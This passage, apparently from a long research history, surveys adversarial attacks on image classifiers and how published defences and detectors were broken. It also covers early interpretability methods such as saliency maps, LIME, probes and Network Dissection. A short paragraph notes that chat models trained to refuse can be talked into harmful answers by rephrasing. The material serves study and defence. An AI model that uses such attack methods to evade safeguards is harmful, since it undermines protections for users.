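The second term compares the logit for $t$ with the highest logit among the other classes. Because it uses logits instead of probabilities, the flattened softmax no longer matters. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and $\kappa$ sets how far the logit for $t$ must exceed the others. Two other versions of the attack limit the number of altered pixels and the largest change to any pixel. All three versions succeeded on every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. Examples made with a high $\kappa$ on an undefended network also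 worked on a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner add that the failure is less surprising if adversarial examples come from a network's near-linear behaviour, because distillation was meant to address blind spots in a highly nonlinear function.

### Detection

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of making networks label them correctly. Within about a year, seven papers proposed ten ways to do this. Three methods used a second neural network as a detector, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two used other statistical tests, and the last two blurred or randomised the input. Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

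"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their inventors believed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five made the network no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

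One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a digit classifier. It caught 98.5 per cent of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier, they succeeded every time, and the average change they needed to make to an image grew only about 10 per cent, from 2.05 to 2.26. A closely related detector did no better. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, catching 70 per cent of even the attacks made without knowledge of the detector meant rejecting 40 per cent of ordinary images.

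These results weaken the idea that all adversarial examples share some detectable feature. The features that detectors had found were specific to particular attacks, and an attacker who knew about a feature could avoid producing it. Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing defences only on MNIST, because several methods that seemed to help there did nothing on CIFAR-10.

### Training against the worst case

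Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, went back to adversarial training but started by stating exactly what a robust network should achieve. Let $S$ be the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance any change that moves no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The goal is to find the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

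In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst loss low on average over all images. If the worst loss is close to zero, no allowed change can mislead the network, whatever method the attacker uses. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method is a crude version of this approach that solves the inner problem in a single step.

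The MIT team used a better solver, projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the allowed range and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + a\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel a small amount $a$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operation $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

The inner problem has many local maxima, so the method might easily miss the worst one. To check, the team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in widely separated places, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that uses only gradients. The results support this conjecture but don't prove it, as the team acknowledged, because an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

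| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% correct | 87.3% correct |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest projected gradient attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The MNIST result was a large improvement, since an ordinary network got only 6.4 per cent of digits right under the weaker one-step attack. The CIFAR-10 result was also much better than anything before it, but the network was still wrong more than half the time under attack, even though the allowed change was about ten times smaller than on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 performance "still far from satisfactory", though they believed that secure networks were within reach.

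Their experiments also show why the earlier version of adversarial training had looked better than it was. With a large $\epsilon$, a network trained on one-step examples learned to handle only the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces, and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. When the team trained a small network against projected gradient descent, it put every digit in the same category, although it could learn to classify the digits well without an attacker.

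Robustness required larger networks and more computation. The CIFAR-10 training took seven attack steps for each update of the weights, or roughly eight times the usual computation. It also reduced accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2 per cent for the same network with ordinary training. The training covered only one kind of change, so a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may not withstand large changes to a few.

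### Guarantees by proof

A figure like 45.8 per cent is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, since somebody may find a better attack. To escape this cycle, researchers have to prove that no attack of a given size can succeed. Proving this is much harder than finding an attack, and in 2017 it worked only on networks far smaller than those in use.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs $\max(0, v)$, where $v$ is the weighted sum of its inputs, so it either passes the sum on unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Fixing which units are active reduces the network to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles well.

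To prove a property, the solver searches for a counterexample. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and outputs the first minus the second. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. If only the first unit is active, the output is $x$, which cannot exceed 1. If only the second is active, the output is also $x$, which is now negative. The units cannot both be active, because $x$ would have to be both positive and negative. If neither is active, the output is zero. No case gives a counterexample, so the claim is true for every input in the range, which ordinary testing could not establish because there are infinitely many of them.

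Checking every case is impractical because a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule while simplex searches for a solution, then repairing the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when repairs do not work.

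The team tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs in eight layers, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The team proved, for example, that a network would always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never advise it if that aircraft was close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the advice. These were safety results for a real application, but the networks were small. AlexNet had roughly 2,000 times as many units in 2012.

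Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used an approximate method instead of an exact one so that they could handle larger networks. The allowed changes to an image produce a set of possible final scores with a complicated shape, which they enclosed in a larger, simpler set. If no point in the larger set changes the label, then no allowed change to the image does either.

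They build the enclosure unit by unit. If the weighted sum $\hat z$ entering a ReLU must lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, they replace the rule $z = \max(0, \hat z)$ with three inequalities:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad (u-l)\,z \le u\hat z - ul$$

These conditions describe a triangle with the true ReLU curve along two of its sides. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, for instance, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. Because every condition is now linear, finding the worst point is a linear programme. Solving one for every image and every wrong label would still take too long, but Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a guaranteed bound on the answer. This is fast enough to use during training, so the network can be trained to be provably robust.

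Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images, on MNIST. Its error provably stayed below 5.8 per cent under any attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A rival method published at about the same time could guarantee only that error stayed below 35 per cent, and it worked only on networks with two layers. Wong and Kolter say their networks were by far the largest anyone had verified, but describe them as medium-sized. Their other tasks were also small, such as reading house numbers and recognising items of clothing.

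The slack in the triangles explains much of the difficulty. Each layer passes its slack to the next, so the enclosure can include scores that no real image would produce. A network may then be robust at some image and still fail the proof. If someone uses the method to screen new inputs, it never misses an adversarial example within the limit, but it raises false alarms. The guarantee also covers only changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, a third of what Mądry's team allowed on the same digits, and does not cover rotated digits or unfamiliar styles of handwriting.

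### The verdict of February 2018

Researchers kept proposing defences, and the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted several of them. In February, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the slopes useless to an attacker without moving the boundary between categories. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

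| Defence | What spoiled the slopes | Images | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | Steps with no slope | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | Steps with no slope, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detecting unusual distances to neighbouring inputs | Misleading slopes | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
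| Randomly resizing and padding the image | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | Very long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which does this with a different image generator | Very long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from an earlier network | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

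The limit on the change is not the same in every row. The last defence, for example, was tested against changes half as large as those used on the CIFAR-10 defences above it, and Mądry's method got over 70 per cent right at that size.

The attacks were fairly simple. If a defence contained a step with no slope, Athalye's team ran the network normally but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. For example, if a defence cleaned up an image and returned nearly the same image, they could compute slopes as if that step changed nothing. If a defence used randomness, they averaged the slopes over many random draws. The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye's team carried one out with complete success.

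The pixel-encoding defence was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow's team had blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly reached 80 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent. That is worse than adversarial training achieved alone, probably because the network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and learned to withstand only that one.

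Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that should have alerted the defences' inventors. One is a one-step attack beating a many-step attack. Another is an attacker without access to the network doing better than one with it. A third is any attack failing when the attacker may change the image without limit. Each of these signs probably means that the attack is stuck, not that the network is robust. A defender also has to rule out every possible attack, since a single successful one refutes the defence.

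The field had made some progress. Mądry's defence held up in the study, with almost exactly the accuracy its inventors had reported, and the study left out two defences with proofs. But most of the robustness gains published by early 2018 appeared only because the tests were weak, and expert reviewers had not noticed.

Judged by its funding, most of this work came from outside the AI risk community. Mądry's team thanked the US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation. Athalye's team had money from the National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and, through a cybersecurity centre, the Hewlett Foundation. Neither list suggests a concern with AI catastrophe. The people breaking defences came mainly from computer security, where trying to defeat a colleague's system is a normal way to assess it.

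Ian Goodfellow gave a more general diagnosis that summer in a lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018). He observed that the defender usually wins if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can train on the attacks. The problem is extremely hard when the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt, and he called this the main reason it remained unsolved. He also described the standard contest, in which the attacker makes small changes to a clean photograph, as a toy game that was useful for basic research but not a model of real security. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a similar criticism that year.

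Even a defence that works may not be worth using. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with the most robust alternative he had, which was less accurate on clean images. The robust classifier made fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7.1 per cent of the images were adversarial. In most uses of image classifiers in 2018 the actual share was far lower, which may be one reason companies were slow to adopt robust models.

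### After 2018

Defences kept failing in the same way. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes two months that Carlini spent with Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry on thirteen newer defences, all of which they broke. Testing had improved in one respect, as all but three of the papers included at least an attempt at an attack designed for their own defence. But these attacks were too weak, and many of the defences again just made the gradients hard to follow. Some of the papers contained long arguments that they had avoided this mistake.

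Carlini blames a shortage of qualified reviewers, among other causes. Each major conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defences, so a few bad ones got through by luck. Researchers also have little reason to attack their own work hard, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

A few years later, Carlini gave alignment researchers a bleaker account in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (about 2024). He showed how the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had changed over time, as measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks from 2020. Accuracy rose steadily until 2020, and at that rate would have reached about 90 per cent by the time of the talk, but it then levelled off. He also demonstrated an attack on a defence from that year's leading security conference. The attack in the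 inventors' own test had raised the network's accuracy when it should have lowered it, so he reversed its direction by changing one character of their code. Accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 5 per cent.

Carlini made his reputation by breaking defences, so he may be inclined to see failure. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) disagree with him about the remedy, but they also conclude in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that work on defences "has stalled". They consider adversarial training still the simplest way to get a measurable gain. Both assessments date from 2024 and cannot rule out later advances, but they show that the basic method in Mądry's paper was still the leading defence seven years after it appeared.

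Eykholt's team, from IBM and Stony Brook University, think researchers' assumptions are partly to blame. Researchers assume the attacker has the whole network and unlimited attempts, and they expect the network to survive without help from the system around it. The team examined a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, would need to know much of a week's access log, which has about 82,000 entries. Even 30 per cent would mean working out some 24,600 entries beyond the 140 a busy doctor might see. Anyone able to do that could probably get round the software altogether. The team suggest watching for the unusual queries attackers send while probing a system.

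Monitoring can help protect many real systems, but not when the attacker has no need to probe them. Goodfellow's lecture cites a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who made adversarial images using four image classifiers and tried them on a fifth. The fifth got between 0 and 6 per cent of them right, though the changes were much larger than those in Mądry's experiments. Someone who attacks in this way sends the target nothing suspicious until the attack itself. Monitoring also doesn't help when anyone can download the network.

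Chat models have the same weakness in a new form. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and they usually do when someone asks plainly. But Carlini pointed out in his talk that people keep finding other ways to ask that get an answer, so a model can seem safe in normal use and fail against someone deliberately trying to get a harmful answer. He expects this problem to be harder than the one with photographs, because no precise definition of a harmful answer exists to train or test against. Text has far fewer possible variations than an image, which might make a defence easier to build, but he worries that nobody would know how to check it. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a chat model.

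Adversarial examples have therefore not faded as networks improved, which supports counting the early work as safety-relevant.

Researchers have also given the problem plenty of attention. Carlini kept a list of every paper on adversarial examples until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university has continued the list with a classifier trained on the original. By 1 September 2026, the group's version had added 2,806 papers in a little under a year, or about eight a day. The true number of new papers on adversarial examples is probably lower, because the classifier accepts any paper it scores at 40 per cent or more and includes some on related subjects, such as tampering with training data. The papers from August 2026 still include new attacks on image classifiers, as well as attacks on chat models and on robots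 that take instructions in ordinary language.

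## How did researchers look inside networks before 2018?

Adversarial examples show that a network's categories can differ from people's, but not what the network relies on instead. Other researchers looked for the answer inside the network. Their work began before anyone attacked deep networks, and many of their methods use the same calculation as the attacks, which holds the weights fixed and computes a gradient with respect to the input pixels. The methods differ in their inputs and outputs.

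### Images that excite a unit

One way to learn what a unit responds to is to run many images through the network and keep those that activate it most. Somebody must then decide how many to keep and what they have in common, and the unit may be responding to only a small part of each. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed making an image instead. The researcher supplies a trained network and picks a unit, and the method returns an artificial image that activates the unit as strongly as possible:

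$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ is the network's fixed weights and offsets, and $\rho$ is the length allowed for the image's vector of pixel values. Without that limit, the problem has no solution even for a first-layer unit, because scaling up the pixel values can make its weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ arbitrarily large. With the length fixed, the best image for such a unit is $\rho w / \lVert w \rVert$, a picture of its own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the method starts with random pixels, takes small steps in the direction that raises the activation, and rescales the image after each step to the average length of a training image.

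Erhan's team, at the University of Montreal, tried activation maximisation on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 2.5 million distorted digits or 100,000 small patches of natural images. A third-layer unit's response is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks, but searches from nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern. Each pattern also tended to activate its own unit far more than the other units. The report is dated June 2009, so this research was under way more than three years before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

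Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, which they believed nobody had done before. They looked for an image that gives a whole category $c$ a high score:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises large pixel values, with strength $\lambda$. They used the raw score $S_c$ because the search can raise the final probability just by lowering the scores of other categories. The resulting images were recognisable but strange, with several aspects of the object scattered across each one.

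The search needs some kind of penalty because an image has so many pixels that patterns can excite a unit strongly yet look like noise to a person. Adversarial changes work for much the same reason. Simonyan's penalty rules out extreme pixel values but doesn't require neighbouring pixels to fit together. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several new penalties because the earlier images were hard to recognise. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who reconstructed images from a layer's activations, penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. By 2016 researchers were limiting the search to images that could be produced by a second network trained to generate realistic ones. The results looked almost like photographs, but the more the penalty or the generator shapes the image, the less certain it is that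 a realistic detail comes from the network under study.

Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka of Google released DeepDream in June 2015. The user chooses a photograph and a layer of the network, and the program changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responds to, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird turns into one. DeepDream became famous for its odd pictures, but related images from the same project also showed that the network had learned some objects wrongly. Its generated pictures of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, probably because few training pictures showed a dumbbell without one.

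In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert compared ways of keeping such images natural. One was to require that the image still excite the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of size. They also generated several different images for the same unit, because a single image can mislead. For example, one unit responded to both animal faces and car bodies, and a single image would probably have shown only one of these.

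All of these methods rely on a person to interpret a picture. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, considers this the main weakness of visualisation, since the interpretation usually comes from the inventors' own inspection. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisation more directly by altering networks so that the optimised images showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed the same. They also found that unaltered networks process optimised images quite differently from natural ones, which matters more for ordinary use. An optimised image may therefore accurately show what excites a unit most and still be a poor guide to what the unit does on photographs.

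### Deconvolution and the repair of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied the narrower question of which parts of a given photograph caused a given activation. A convolutional network slides a small patch of weights, called a filter, across the image to produce a grid of results called a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero (the ReLU step) and often shrinks the grid by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

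In deconvolution, a researcher gives the network an image and chooses one activation to study. The method sets every other activation in that layer to zero and works back to the pixels one layer at a time. Pooling cannot be undone exactly, so the method records where the largest value in each region came from. If a region holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 3, pooling keeps the 5, and the backward pass returns it to its original position and fills the others with zeros. The method then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The output resembles a small piece of the original image, with the parts that drove the activation emphasised.

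Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to show which patterns in the input images produced the nine strongest activations of many feature maps. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh and text, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses. One fifth-layer feature map responded to photographs whose subjects had little in common, and deconvolution showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

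Zeiler and Fergus then examined AlexNet and found two faults in its early layers. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing (false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely) because the first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time. To correct these faults, they reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The top-five error rate on ImageNet validation images fell from 18.2 per cent for a single AlexNet to 16.5 per cent for the new network. The new network also had full connections in three layers where AlexNet's were split between two processors, so these changes may not account for the whole improvement.

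People with no interest in AI catastrophe did such work partly because they wanted to improve their networks. Zeiler and Fergus complained that, without knowing why networks perform well, people can improve them only by trial and error. The US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation funded their work.

In their simplest test, which needs no backward pass, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the most likely label became "tennis ball". This was evidence that the network had located the dog rather than relying on the background. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel. So a feature's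 strong activation does not show that it determines the output.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affected a model's output. Simonyan and colleagues produced one with a single backward pass. The researcher puts in an image $I_0$ and a category $c$. Close to $I_0$, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

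The size of each weight indicates how much a small change to that pixel would change the score. A colour pixel has three weights, and the map records the largest absolute value. To test the maps, the team used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the images. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but it had been trained on the objects' positions, whereas Simonyan's network was trained only on labels.

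The team also showed that deconvolution is nearly the same calculation. The two methods differ only at the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was active on the way forward, whatever the sign of the returning signal. Deconvolution passes the returning signal if it is positive, whether or not the unit was active. A later method, guided backpropagation, requires both:

| Value entering the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
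|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive maps, but by 2018 there was reason to doubt them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Justin Gilmer and Ian Goodfellow, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the top layer. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers, which suggests that these maps mostly trace the edges in the image. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

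Plain gradients have a different problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The slope at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input. The same can happen in a large network that is already confident, because strengthening strong evidence further does not change the output.

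Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and averages the slope over every point on the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the credit given to all the inputs adds up to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $F$ is the network's output. Approximating the average slope requires computing the slope at between 20 and 300 points.

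Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from general requirements because they could not design an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. A natural test is to alter the pixels with the most credit and see whether the score drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. One of their requirements was that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical explanations, a condition that some rival methods break. They also proved that, among methods that average slopes along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

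The proof does not rule out averaging over several paths, which also satisfies the requirements and can give a different answer. For a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while an average over paths that change one input at a time gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions under different conditions. The choice of baseline also affects the answer. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so in a photograph of a black cat the blackest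 parts of the cat get no credit.

### LIME and the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explained single decisions without opening the network at all. Their method, LIME, takes any classifier and one input, and returns a short list of the parts of the input that counted for or against the decision. It looks for a simple model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ near the input $x$:

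$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ there, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. For a photograph, the method divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum with one weight per patch. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Only a few patches, ten in one example, may have a nonzero weight. Explaining one decision of a large image network took about ten minutes.

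The best-known test used a classifier that the team had deliberately made bad. It was a simple classifier that took its input from the inner layers of a Google image network. The team trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

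The team then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight decisions were right, one husky in snow was labelled a wolf, and one wolf without snow was labelled a husky. The students saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
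| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is fair evidence that explanations can help people find a fault they would otherwise miss, although the team acknowledges that the sample was small. The experiment also had no comparison group. The same students answered the same questions twice, and some might have become more suspicious the second time even without the explanations. The students were not shown a good classifier, so we don't know whether the explanations would have made them distrust that one too.

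Another of the team's experiments involved a more realistic mistake. A classifier trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity got 94 per cent right on held-out posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, 99 per cent of them from the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, it got only 57.3 per cent right. A version trained after the team removed many such words got 69 per cent of the web pages right but did worse on the original test, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier. Most people recruited online chose the better one using the explanations. Testing doesn't reveal a fault that the test data share with the training data, which is also why a network can score well and still fail in use.

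Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME's explanations. A list of image patches cannot convey that a classifier labelled a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. And if the classifier's behaviour is far from a weighted sum even close to the input, there may be no simple model that imitates it well, though LIME can estimate how good the imitation is.

### Linear probes

Probing tests whether a layer holds a particular kind of information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took a layer's activations $h_k$ for many labelled images and trained a simple classifier on them:

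$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

A linear probe is trained to classify inputs from one layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the probe's error rate. If it is low, a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to separate the categories.

Later layers cannot contain more information about a picture than earlier ones, because each layer computes its values from the one before, but they can make the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture file printed as code. Only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run away.

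In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of ImageNet validation images. The error was 88 per cent after the third block of layers, 67 per cent after the tenth and 31 per cent after the last. It fell almost without interruption, although training had directly optimised only the final output. Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar pattern in 2013 when they trained classifiers on successive layers and tested them on a different set of photographs. Accuracy rose from 44.8 per cent on the first layer to 86.2 per cent on the fifth.

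Probe results are easy to misread. On handwritten digits, a probe on the pixels had an error of about 8 per cent, while a probe on the layers of an untrained network with random weights had an error of about 2 per cent. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned a category. A probe with enough inputs can also fit random labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that its results would then be meaningless. Perhaps the most important limit is that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. The researcher must also choose what to look for, so a probe trained to find wolves would not reveal a network's reliance on snow.

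### Units or directions

Activation maximisation and deconvolution usually begin by picking a unit, which assumes that single units mean something. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), the paper that reported adversarial examples, first challenged this assumption by showing that random combinations of units seemed as interpretable as single units. This finding drew less attention than adversarial examples, but it began a dispute over whether single units are meaningful, which has outlasted many of the methods.

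Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations with randomly chosen weights. For each unit and each direction, they collected the images that produced the highest values. In a digit network, one unit responded most to digits with a diagonal straight stroke, while one random direction responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the photographs for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single units have no special role.

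The evidence was thin. Szegedy's team judged the rows of images by eye and did not report how many units or directions looked meaningful. A row of similar images is also weak evidence of meaning, because if a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along any direction may well resemble each other, even if that direction stands for nothing.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$, they found the level that its activation exceeds only 0.5 per cent of the time and marked the regions of every image above that level. They then compared these regions, $M_k$, with the regions $L_c$ that people had marked for each concept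 $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is the area shared by a unit's region and a concept's region, divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, because two regions that together cover 100 pixels need to share only five. They report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit. For the units in AlexNet's fifth layer that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 82 per cent of the labels written by people but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because the collection had few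 suitable words for simple patterns.

In their central test, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activations of all 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Rotation replaces units with mixtures of units. For example, if one unit detects lamps and another detects dogs, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that each depend on both lamps and dogs. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The loss of detectors had nothing to do with how well the network could classify, because the rotation can be undone. If $g$ is the rest of the network and $r$ is the rotated activations, $g(Q^\top r)$ gives exactly the original answers.

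Other comparisons in the same paper support the idea that a network's accuracy is separate from how many readable units it has. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the width of the fifth layer produced many more detectors at almost the same accuracy, but widening it further added few new concepts. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

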